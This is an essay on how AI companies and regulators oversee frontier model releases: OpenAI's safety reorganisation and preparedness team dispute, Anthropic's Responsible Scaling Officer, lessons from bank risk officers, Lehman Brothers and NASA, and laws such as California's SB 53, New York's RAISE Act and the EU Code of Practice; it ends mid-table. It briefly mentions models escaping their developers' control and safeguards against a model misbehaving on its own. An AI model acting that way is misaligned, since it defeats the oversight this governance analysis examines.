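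OpenAI was merging its safety and research organisations at the time. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) relays details from a memo seen by Wired. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had already led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese while the company looked for a permanent replacement. By mid-August OpenAI was calling Jain "our head of safety", without the word "interim".

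Chen justified the merger by saying that OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them faster, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

This is a serious argument. Alder, the invented model, has a filter that blocks 97% of attacks when the target is 99%. A safety researcher who joins the project in November can have the training data changed, ask for more engineers to work on the filter and hear about the March launch date before anyone has promised it to a customer. A reviewer from a separate department might first see the model in late February, when the only useful recommendation left is to delay the launch. The faster a company releases models, the less time that reviewer has. OpenAI had also put its safety teams under Glaese, who had a background in alignment.

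The opposing case concerns disagreements between the researcher and the project's leaders. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a commentary on Substack, points out that the safety teams report to Glaese and Glaese reports to Chen, who is responsible for producing better models. If Alder's safety researcher insists on three more weeks, her objection goes to people whose own work would be delayed. They may also decide her pay and her next job. Even if she isn't afraid of them, after four months with the Alder team she may want the launch nearly as much as they do, and come to think that 97% is quite good.

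Both arguments can be right, because influence matters most while a model is still easy to change, and independence matters most in the last weeks before a launch. A company could place most of its safety staff inside research and keep a few outside to judge the result. OpenAI's SAG is a little like this, though the chief executive's control over the group limits its independence.

The merger also complicates the head of safety's proposed veto over training runs. If Glaese were the vice president who had approved a run, Jain would have to overrule her own manager to block it, which would give her a reason to use the veto sparingly.

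Since the merger, OpenAI has kept some training on hold for weeks and withdrawn GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers objected to the model's behaviour. Supporters of integration could cite both as early results, although the first pauses followed the Hugging Face break-in, which would have forced changes under almost any reporting line. Stan notes that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader once before, less than two years earlier. A second merger would have been unnecessary if the first had solved the coordination problem, although the company had grown and sped up a great deal in between.

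### Whether OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team

In mid-August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had reportedly divided the work by subject, with different people responsible for biological risks and cybersecurity. OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of its planned share listing. Altman had asked employees to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT.

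*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the team's work continued and nobody appeared to have lost a job, but raises the concern that no single team now had the whole picture. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defending the restructuring on the grounds that it would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". One source told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" among staff that the company was not focused enough.

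OpenAI then denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Engadget, adding that the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". ETV Bharat received an identical statement for its article *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). Engadget apologised for inaccurate information and wrote that Scandinaro's departure from the post was the only change to the team. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first, but left the rest of the article unchanged. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

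In both accounts, different leaders are in charge of different risks, and Scandinaro no longer leads preparedness as a whole. OpenAI added that the leaders report to Jain, whom it had not previously named as the executive in charge of this work. The accounts differ on whether these people still form a team. OpenAI could easily settle this by publishing how many people are in the team, whether they meet as a group, and who leads them from day to day.

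Whether someone combines the subject leaders' findings matters more to a release decision than what the group is called, especially if the safeguards for biology and cybersecurity rely on the same monitoring staff. Under OpenAI's account, that person is presumably Jain, who also runs the rest of safety systems. The SAG should also combine the findings, but it depends on what the subject leaders send it.

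The change was also less new than the dispute makes it look. OpenAI had said in April 2025 that preparedness work was spread across several teams, and it had no head of preparedness for most of that year. It put one person in charge again when it hired Scandinaro, then gave that up within months. His new subject matches the third area in OpenAI's statement, so he may be one of the leaders who report to Jain. If so, he has gone from being responsible for all the catastrophic risks to being responsible for one. That one may be the most important, since OpenAI released its first model at the High level for self-improvement in November.

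### Anthropic's two Responsible Scaling Officers

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* records that Anthropic has promised to have an RSO since the first version of its policy, in September 2023. The first was Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who was also chief technology officer. In October 2024 he handed the post to Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, according to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools. McCandlish therefore held it for at most 13 months.

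Anthropic does not appear to have announced a successor to Kaplan, so he probably still holds the post. If so, he would have held it for about 26 months by early December 2026, longer than OpenAI's three Heads of Preparedness combined.

Kaplan is also chief science officer, which gives him an interest in the success of the company's research. This conflicts with his risk role because the models whose release he has to approve are the main product of that research.

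Kaplan's standing in the company also makes him hard to pressure. Altman could hire Scandinaro and drop his title six months later with little public explanation. Amodei would find it much more awkward to remove Kaplan, a fellow co-founder. Kaplan also knows the science well enough to notice a weak test, and he does not have to wait for another department to tell him what a model can do. An outsider hired as a full-time officer would have fewer reasons to approve a doubtful launch, but would be less likely to hear about the doubts in time.

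How much Kaplan's approval adds to that of Amodei, the chief executive, depends partly on whether the two tend to agree about risk. It adds little if they do, however secure Kaplan's position, but if they tend to disagree, he is about as well placed to refuse approval as any employee could be.

Kaplan also cannot spend all his time on the job. When he took over, Anthropic was hiring a Head of Responsible Scaling, presumably to do much of the daily work. This arrangement can work, but the officer then approves a release based largely on what someone more junior has told him.

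### What former safety staff have said

Departing staff have said a good deal about OpenAI in public. Most of their criticism is about the company's priorities, and they have said much less about particular launches.

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on keeping future AI systems under human control. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but the team reportedly never received that much. OpenAI dissolved the team after both leaders had left.

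Leike's complaint carries weight because he led the work and a broken promise about computing power can be checked. But his team did long-term research, so a shortage of computing power would not show that OpenAI had ignored a warning about a product it was about to release.

Miles Brundage advised OpenAI on its readiness for AI that can do most work as well as people. He resigned in October 2024 after more than six years there and wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready". He said he left partly because of limits on what he could publish. A colleague who had worked on tests for dangerous capabilities left soon afterwards because OpenAI had dissolved Brundage's team. In a farewell message to staff, the colleague thanked the company for supporting neglected research, which suggests the relationship had not simply broken down.

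Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called the race among large technology companies to build AI systems "reckless". OpenAI answered that it was "proud of our track record providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, according to Fortune (2024). The reply is too general to test and does not address whether the company had acted on its researchers' advice.

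David Robinson was closer to release decisions than any of the others. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the safety reports for 12 launches, and he explained his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic in October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he argues that OpenAI moves from one launch to the next too fast to take enough care, and he blames the company's culture rather than a missing rule. He wants AI companies to work as rigorously as a nuclear plant does. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

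If Robinson is right, a veto alone would not solve the problem. An officer with a veto still depends on colleagues to look hard for faults and report them early, and in a culture of constant launches they may not have the time. Still, a veto or a minimum testing period would be one of the more direct ways to slow the sprint he describes, since staff under pressure could point to it.

None of these statements describes an officer who advised against a particular release and was overruled. The former employees may not have seen such a case, or they may be keeping quiet for legal reasons or out of loyalty. One told a journalist that safety procedures were shared with so few people inside OpenAI that it was hard to know what the company had promised and whether it had kept those promises. Employees in that position could work there for years without learning that OpenAI's leaders had overruled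 the SAG.

No one who has held Anthropic's risk post has given comparable testimony. Both of its RSOs co-founded the company and still work there, so their lack of public criticism is weak evidence that the arrangement works.

### What turnover can and cannot prove

The departures alone may not show how OpenAI regards risk. Lawfare relied on them in 2024 when it argued that the best explanation for the end of Superalignment was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. The list of departures has grown since then. Gizmodo counted Leike, Brundage, Heidecke, the chief futurist Joshua Achiam, and Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on mental health. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) adds Agarwal, the SAG's former chair, who left in July 2026, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been at OpenAI for less than a year.

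But senior people were leaving across OpenAI that summer. Axios also lists among the departures the second-in-command, who had health problems, the former chief operating officer, and the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser. One of its sources called the exits an overdue removal of weak leaders. Dresser stayed about eight months, almost exactly the average for a Head of Preparedness, so a short tenure doesn't by itself show that OpenAI had lost interest in the work.

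People also leave for reasons unrelated to pressure. Candela wanted to write software. Scandinaro left Anthropic for a better-paid and more senior job at OpenAI, but someone simply counting safety departures would hold that against Anthropic. Gizmodo mocked the turnover at OpenAI but conceded that it had no direct evidence that Heidecke had left because the company was cutting safety procedures to launch faster. In a young industry, where safety work fits best within a company may keep changing, and the jobs would change with it.

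A long tenure is just as ambiguous. An officer may stay for years because she approves everything and nobody has a reason to remove her, or because she is respected and usually gets her way. Kaplan's 26 months fit either explanation. Even a resignation can be a sign of influence if the officer had earlier won several arguments by threatening to resign.

Later events also weaken Lawfare's conclusion in one respect. After most of the people on Gizmodo's list had left, OpenAI held up its largest training run for weeks and said publicly that its best model was Critical. A company with no interest in catastrophic risk would probably have done neither. The departures may still have made OpenAI less careful, but nobody can observe what it would have done if those people had stayed.

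The evidence of pressure would be stronger if an officer had objected in writing, the company had launched anyway, and the officer had lost her post or staff soon afterwards. No such sequence is on the public record at either company.

Short tenures make the job harder to do well, whatever causes them. A new head needs time to learn which tests are reliable and which colleagues play down bad results. In six months, Scandinaro could have helped plan a major model or assess the finished one, but probably not both. He would also have had little time to build the standing that an adviser without a veto needs to delay a launch.

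How quickly a company fills an empty post is better evidence of its priorities than how often the post becomes empty. OpenAI named a new chief revenue officer as soon as Dresser's departure was announced. It left preparedness without a head for ten months in 2025 and apparently for four more in 2026, while it was releasing the first models it had rated Critical. The company may believe Jain and her subject leaders cover the work. In that case, the Head of Preparedness was never essential to a launch, and whoever held the title would have had trouble stopping one.

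## What banking and spaceflight show about internal risk officers

Risk posts at AI companies are new, and arguments over releases rarely become public. Banks have had chief risk officers since the 1990s, and official investigators have examined how Lehman Brothers and NASA proceeded despite internal warnings. These older cases are better evidence of what a risk officer can do when the organisation wants to go ahead.

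### The executive's sum

Alder, the invented model whose filter blocks 97% of attacks instead of 99%, can illustrate, with equally invented figures, how an officer's powers affect a decision. Launching on 3 March rather than 24 March would earn the company an extra $30 million, but the weaker filter might let someone use Alder to cause a disaster that does $20 billion of damage. The chief executive puts the added chance of this at 1 in 1,000, so the expected harm is $20 million (0.001 × $20 billion). That is $10 million less than the extra earnings, so he favors launching. The risk officer puts the chance at 3 in 1,000, which makes the expected harm $60 million, so she wants to wait.

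The executive launches if

*G* > *p* × *H* + *C*

where *G* is the gain from launching now, *p* is his estimate of the added chance of disaster, *H* is the damage it would do, and *C* is what it costs him to go against the officer.

| Officer's power | Cost of going against her (*C*) | What the executive does |
|---|---|---|
| She advises, and nobody else hears of it | Nothing | Launches, $10 million ahead |
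| She advises, and the board receives her written objection | $15 million | Waits |
| He needs her approval but can replace her | $8 million | Replaces her and launches, $2 million ahead |
| He needs her approval, and her team would leave with her | $25 million | Waits |
| She has a veto and can go to the board, and only the board can remove her | He cannot launch alone | Waits, unless he persuades her or the directors |

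An officer's advice can affect the decision only by changing the executive's risk estimate or by being costly to ignore. He is indifferent between releasing and waiting at a risk of 1.5 in 1,000. If he respects the officer enough to average their estimates, he gets 2 in 1,000, which means $40 million of expected harm, and he waits. If she cannot move his estimate that far, she has to rely on *C*, the cost of ignoring her. A required approval also relies on *C* if he can dismiss her, because *C* is then the cost of finding someone else who will sign. Only the veto stops the decision from depending on his estimate.

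A risk officer can fully persuade the executive and still fail to stop a launch, because most of the $20 billion loss would fall on people outside the company. Suppose the executive counts only the quarter that the company might pay in lawsuits and lost business. At the officer's own estimate of 3 in 1,000, the expected cost to the company is $15 million. That is still less than the gain from launching, so the executive could agree with her entire report and launch anyway.

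A veto is costly when the officer is wrong. If the true chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, waiting gives up $30 million in sales to avoid $20 million of expected harm. She may also lean towards refusing, because she would be blamed for a disaster but get little credit for the sales. The board also helps here, because the executive can appeal to it.

### Risk officers and bank losses

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether banks with stronger risk management took fewer dangerous risks. They also considered the possibility that risk management makes no difference because banks appoint risk managers to satisfy supervisors and leave power with the traders.

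"Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk" scored 72 large American bank holding companies for each year from 1994 to 2009. Four of the six items in its index cover whether the bank has a chief risk officer, whether the officer is an executive, whether the officer is among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two cover whether any independent director on the board's risk committee has experience in finance and whether the committee meets more often than average. The paper measures tail risk as the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which was 4.7% for the average bank.

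In the simplest comparison, a bank that scored one standard deviation higher on the index (roughly the typical distance from the average) had 5.4% lower tail risk the following year. When Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself in other years, the difference was 13.2%. The average loss on a very bad day fell from 4.7% to about 4.4% by the first estimate or 4.1% by the second, a useful but modest reduction.

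Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008. It is less clear that their risk managers had limited their holdings of the mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis. These banks seemed to hold less of them, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the very largest banks holding disproportionately more.

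The index combines the officer's power with the board's attention. When the researchers separated the two, lower tail risk during the crisis was associated mainly with a better board committee, while higher relative pay for the officer was associated with higher profits. When they compared each bank with itself over the whole period, neither factor alone had a significant link to tail risk. Merely having a chief risk officer could not have distinguished the good banks from the bad ones, since every bank in the sample had one by 2008. The study therefore supports a strong risk department under an attentive board more than a powerful officer.

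Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, looked more directly at whom the risk officer answers to. They collected data on 372 American banks as of 2006 and followed their share prices from July 2007 to December 2008. They had data on reporting lines for 85 of the larger banks, whose shares lost 26% on average.

Banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had returns 24 to 33 percentage points higher than otherwise similar banks with neither reporting line, depending on the control variables. Banks whose officer reported to the chief executive had returns 28 to 37 points lower. Having the officer on the executive board made no significant difference.

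These effects are huge, but only seven officers reported to the board and six to the chief executive, so one or two unusual banks could have produced much of the result. The size of the effects is therefore unreliable, though their direction is plausible, since a chief executive who wants growth has a reason to keep bad news from the directors.

Aebi and colleagues also found, in their main results, that banks with a risk committee did worse than banks without one, but that returns rose by 5 to 7 percentage points for each additional committee meeting a year. By those figures, a committee had to meet about seven times a year before its bank did better than banks without one. The average committee met about four times.

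Banks with more independent directors did no better, and in some of the comparisons they did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards may have pushed banks to take risks that shareholders liked at the time. This weakens the case for giving risk officers access to the board, because directors who want faster growth would also overrule their objections.

### Cautious banks may choose strong officers

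Neither study was an experiment. A cautious bank may avoid risky loans and also appoint a strong risk officer, in which case the officer gets credit for caution the bank already had. But a bank that plans to take large risks may hire a strong officer to manage them, which would make strong officers look less effective than they are.

Ellul and Yerramilli looked for signs of each pattern after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. The banks that lost most in the crisis had weaker controls than other banks over the next decade and did not improve them any faster. If banks chose their officers to match their risks, these banks should have strengthened their controls most. The results fit the idea that a bank's culture determines both its risks and its officer.

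The link between the index and tail risk held when each bank was compared with itself over time, which rules out an unchanging culture as the explanation. But the link could also appear if a bank became more cautious and both cut its risks and promoted its risk officer in the same year. To address this, the study used a factor that would strengthen a bank's controls without directly changing its appetite for risk. This factor was the average improvement between 1998 and 2000 at other banks of similar size, and the link held again.

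This test is clever but inconclusive, because banks of similar size face the same markets and laws, which could affect both their controls and their risks. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changing attitudes to risk cannot be the whole explanation. Aebi and colleagues had no comparable test. They measured governance before the crisis, so the losses cannot have caused the reporting lines, but a cautious culture could have led to both the reporting lines and the smaller losses.

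It is also hard to tell whether risk officers make AI companies more cautious. Anthropic has the most clearly defined risk officer and stricter safeguards than many rivals, but its founders may have wanted both from the beginning, so the officer may not be the reason for the safeguards.

### How Lehman Brothers moved its limits

Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in September 2008, had most of the tools a risk officer could want. Its models measured risk accurately, and staff reported breaches of its limits to senior management and the board. It had told its regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that it could not exceed its firm-wide limit under any circumstances. But "management decided to adjust the risk limits to adapt to business goals", Valukas (2010) told Congress in *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner*.

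In May 2007, Lehman committed to its largest single investment, the property company Archstone. It was clear beforehand that the deal would take the bank over its limit. Lehman went ahead with the deal and raised the limit. It exceeded the new limit for much of the second half of the year and raised it again at the end of the year.

Managers had already stopped applying a separate limit on the size of single deals because it was making them lose profitable business. By July 2007, Lehman had committed itself to about 30 deals above that limit. Lehman also left commercial property, one of its riskiest holdings, out of its tests of whether it could survive a crisis. Tests it shared with the SEC showed possible losses of less than $4 billion. When staff experimentally added the missing assets in 2008, the possible losses rose to $9.4 billion in one scenario and $13.4 billion in another.

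Lehman's risk department reported to the head of a business line in 2006 and 2007, although SEC rules required it to be independent. According to Financial Training Partners' *Lehman's Worst Offense*, the chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, resisted an increase in the bank's appetite for risk in 2007. Lehman replaced her later that year with its chief financial officer, who had no experience in risk management. She probably wasn't moved for lack of expertise, since she was a former mortgage trader with a doctorate in economics, according to the magazine *CFO*. A training firm's article is much weaker evidence than an examiner's findings, but if it is right, Antoncic objected, the bank went ahead, and she lost her post. Nobody has documented such a sequence at OpenAI or Anthropic.

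Valukas found no good legal claim against the managers over these investments, because they had honestly expected a profit. In the terms of the Alder example, their *p* was too low, and *C* was close to zero. The SEC could have raised *C*. In October 2007 its staff learned that Lehman was more than 20% over a limit the bank had recently increased, but they only asked whether the bank had reported the breach to the right people internally.

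An AI company can raise its own limits by changing its framework shortly before a launch. An officer's approval is worth much more if the people who want the launch cannot rewrite the standard she applies.

### The Columbia board's answer

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted to take that power away from the space shuttle's managers. Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven, after a piece of insulating foam had struck it during launch. The Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) blamed NASA's organisation and culture as much as the foam.

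NASA had many safety staff, but programmes such as the shuttle bought their services from NASA's centres, so the staff depended on the managers whose work they checked. One official at the Johnson Space Center advised the shuttle programme on safety and also ran a review of its safety for headquarters, so he was assessing his own work. At meetings, safety staff usually had less information and less capacity for analysis than the engineers and managers they were supposed to challenge. The investigators thought that cost and schedule could influence such people "easily and unintentionally".

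They also thought NASA had become used to warning signs. Foam had struck the shuttle on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers came to treat those flights as evidence of safety. Meanwhile, NASA was working towards a fixed date for delivering part of the International Space Station.

The investigators recommended a separate Technical Engineering Authority. Under the proposal, published by Spaceflight Now, only the authority could grant exceptions to technical standards. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's schedule or costs. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, as quoted by Warwick in FlightGlobal.

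If Alder's maker had such an authority, engineers with no stake in the launch date would control the filter's 99% target. The chief executive could not decide that 97% was close enough. To get an exception, he would have to show the authority that the weaker filter was safe. Before the Challenger disaster of 1986, NASA had instead required a contractor to prove that it was not safe to launch.

This proposal also addresses the main objection to independent reviewers, that they know too little and arrive too late. The authority's engineers would write the standards and study failures throughout a shuttle's life. They would take part in the engineering without being responsible for the budget or the deadline. OpenAI's merger of safety and research involved its safety staff earlier but did not give them that independence.

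The investigators' model was the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its technical authority is separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule, its leaders insist on hearing minority opinions, and its director serves at least eight years. OpenAI's Heads of Preparedness have averaged less than eight months in the job. The investigators also cited the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks US Air Force rockets before launch. Those rockets failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones.

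Neither record proves that independence was the cause. The Navy also has intensive training and relative protection from budget pressure, and the Air Force and commercial companies may have flown different rockets. But the two examples show that an organisation can give technical staff this much power and still operate submarines or launch rockets.

Getting an organisation to hand over the power may be the harder part. After the Challenger disaster, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout NASA. NASA created the office but withheld the authority, and the Columbia investigators made much the same recommendation 17 years later.

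### Three lines: own, challenge, check

Many companies divide responsibility for risk using the three lines model, in which managers own the risks, risk officers challenge the managers, and internal auditors check both and report to the board. The model spread quickly after the financial crisis. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it.

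*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how AI developers could use the three lines model. Research leads and product managers would own the risks of their projects, and an executive such as the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer would have final responsibility. A chief risk officer would lead the people who challenge them, and would report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Most large technology companies already have internal auditors, who would need to learn about AI. Smaller research companies would have to appoint them.

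Schuett sees three ways this could reduce risk. Clear roles would expose dangers that nobody was managing. Auditors would find safeguards that looked good on paper but did not work, such as a filter with a gap. Directors, who work part-time and learn most of what they know about the company from executives, would have someone inside it who did not answer to those executives.

At Anthropic, Jared Kaplan would be on both sides of this division. Schuett would make him an owner of the risk as chief scientific officer, while as internal risk officer he would have to challenge the risk's owners. An internal auditor could report this conflict to the board but could not challenge the owners in his place.

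The model does not by itself give a risk officer a veto. She can tell the managers that Alder's filter is too weak, and they can disagree. The Columbia investigators thought the technical authority should own the safety requirements, not merely comment on how others applied them. Their approach gives the officer more power over a launch, but it also makes her responsible for the requirements, so somebody else has to check whether they are any good.

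Critics of the three lines model say that risk officers work too closely with the people who make the money and gradually adopt their attitudes. Officers may also see only what managers choose to show them. With so many people responsible for risk, each may assume that another has dealt with it. Schuett thinks that a company can reduce these problems through careful design, but concedes that he found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. Companies may have adopted the model by copying one another, so its popularity is only weak evidence that it works. Scandals at companies that used it are also weak evidence against it, since those companies may have used it badly.

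### How much carries over to AI

An AI company's risk officer would probably have less influence than a bank's, even with the same formal powers, partly because AI companies lack data on losses. Ellul and Yerramilli could calculate a bank's tail risk from about a dozen bad days every year. Nobody has a comparable record of disasters caused with the help of AI, so the argument over Alder could go on for decades. If the officer is right that each such launch carries a 3 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the company has a 74% chance of getting through 100 launches without one (0.997¹⁰⁰). If the executive is right, the chance is 90%. A hundred safe launches would be only slight evidence for his view, but they would probably make her much easier to ignore, as the earlier foam strikes did at NASA.

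Banks also have agreed measures of risk. An officer at Lehman could report that the bank was 20% over its limit, whereas Alder's officer has to argue about whether a model's help to novices is "significant". Better measures would help her win arguments about facts, but they would not have been enough at Lehman, where everyone could see the numbers and management changed the limit.

A bank's risk officer can also warn the chief executive that a supervisor will object. This makes it riskier to overrule her, provided the supervisor does more than the SEC did at Lehman. Most AI developers have no supervisor with comparable powers over their risk-taking, so their risk officers depend more on the board.

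The bank studies also measured harm to the banks themselves, through their shares and profits. A bank's owners have a reason to prevent that harm, at least in the long run. The worst harm from an AI model would fall mostly on strangers, so an AI company's owners have less reason to support a strict officer. Schuett adds that findings from other industries may not transfer, because AI companies concentrate on research and AI can cause a wider range of harm than most products.

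An AI company makes a limited number of major releases a year, so a risk officer could examine each one closely, whereas traders can change a bank's risks faster than any risk department can follow. In this respect a release is more like a shuttle launch, with a date, a formal go-ahead and a team that has been preparing for months. But an AI company that postpones a release may lose customers to a rival, a risk NASA did not face when it postponed a shuttle launch.

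## What laws and governments add to internal decisions

A bank's risk officer can warn the chief executive that a regulator will object, and risk officers at AI companies are starting to be able to give similar warnings. California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of the voluntary frameworks into legal duties, and in 2026 the US government intervened directly in releases by Anthropic and OpenAI. These laws can make it riskier for a company to overrule an internal risk officer, though none of them gives the officer a veto.

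### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, was a compromise that took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 that would have required outside safety audits and a way to shut models down, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

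The final text of *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The main duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law would not cover a company that built a model with dangerous abilities using less computing power. A state department must advise every year on whether to update the definitions.

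A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

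California requires the company's framework to cover ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators and internal governance. The company must also describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy", but it can choose who does the review and whether that person can stop the launch.

The company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a model. Google's three-week delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's six-week delay with Grok 4 would now probably break the law, if the models were large enough. Calling a release "experimental" would be a weak defense, because the law exempts only access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model.

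Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, which is up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework. That is small next to the gain from a launch. In the invented example, the chief executive of Alder's maker expected a net gain of $10 million from launching on 3 March with a weak filter. Even a guaranteed fine of $1 million would leave a gain of $9 million. The fines alone would change his mind only if a court found more than ten violations and imposed the maximum for each. He might worry more about an investigation that made the risk officer's memo public.

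The officer also gains some personal protection under SB 53. The law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include a Head of Preparedness, a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and many of their staff. Such an employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or her superiors if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

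Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. This partly fills a gap at OpenAI, where the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has no stated right to take a disagreement to the board. But if reports are shared only quarterly, an objection to Alder raised in late February might not reach the directors until May.

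How much the law helps her depends on what the company's framework says. If it lets the chief executive reject her advice, he breaks no law by doing so, and she would have to argue that Alder itself is a specific and substantial danger. If it requires her signature and he launches without it, she has a clear violation to report. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the RSO's approval for relevant releases, but the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, so it is doubtful that California could enforce the approval requirement directly.

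### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 came about five weeks after it took effect, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had rated its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring, at that level, safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and argued that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

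OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on proxy tests. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and found them unambiguous. The Midas Project thought OpenAI should at least have clarified its rules before the release.

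OpenAI also cited the SAG, which had agreed that the model lacked long-range autonomy. That suggests the law gives advisers some leverage, since the release would have been harder to defend if the SAG had not agreed. But executives now have a legal reason, as well as a commercial one, to want a favourable opinion.

SB 53 excuses misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. It has no such exception for a company that breaks its own framework, so a court could find OpenAI's interpretation honest and still rule against the company. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have brought a case over the model.

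A company can also avoid a violation by changing its framework first. SB 53 allows material changes as long as the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Alder's maker could lower its target for the filter from 99% to 95% on 2 March, launch the next day, and publish the new target and its justification by 1 April. Lehman Brothers changed its limits in much the same way, but did not have to tell the public. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the law's minimum standard low because a company can adopt the plan it likes and change it as needed, provided it does not violate the plan or lie about it.

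### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version, much closer to California's law, on 27 March 2026. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. New York also adopted California's $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

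New York will give companies 72 hours to report incidents, compared with 15 days in California, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. MultiState also reports that negotiators dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protection. If so, a risk officer in New York would have to rely on more general employment law for protection.

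The most important difference may be the regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office with rulemaking power in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department's cybersecurity rules already require financial companies to appoint a chief information security officer, who must report to the board. If its new powers extend that far, the department could require something similar for AI risk. A developer could then no longer leave the post empty for ten months, as OpenAI did with its Head of Preparedness.

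### The European Code of Practice

The European Union goes furthest in defining who should do what. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A company can show compliance by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

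One of the ten commitments in that chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is about allocating responsibility for systemic risk. It divides that responsibility into four parts and describes an arrangement that a large company can adopt if it wants regulators to presume that it complies.

| Responsibility | Who holds it in the model arrangement |
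|---|---|
| Oversight of how the company manages risk | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body |
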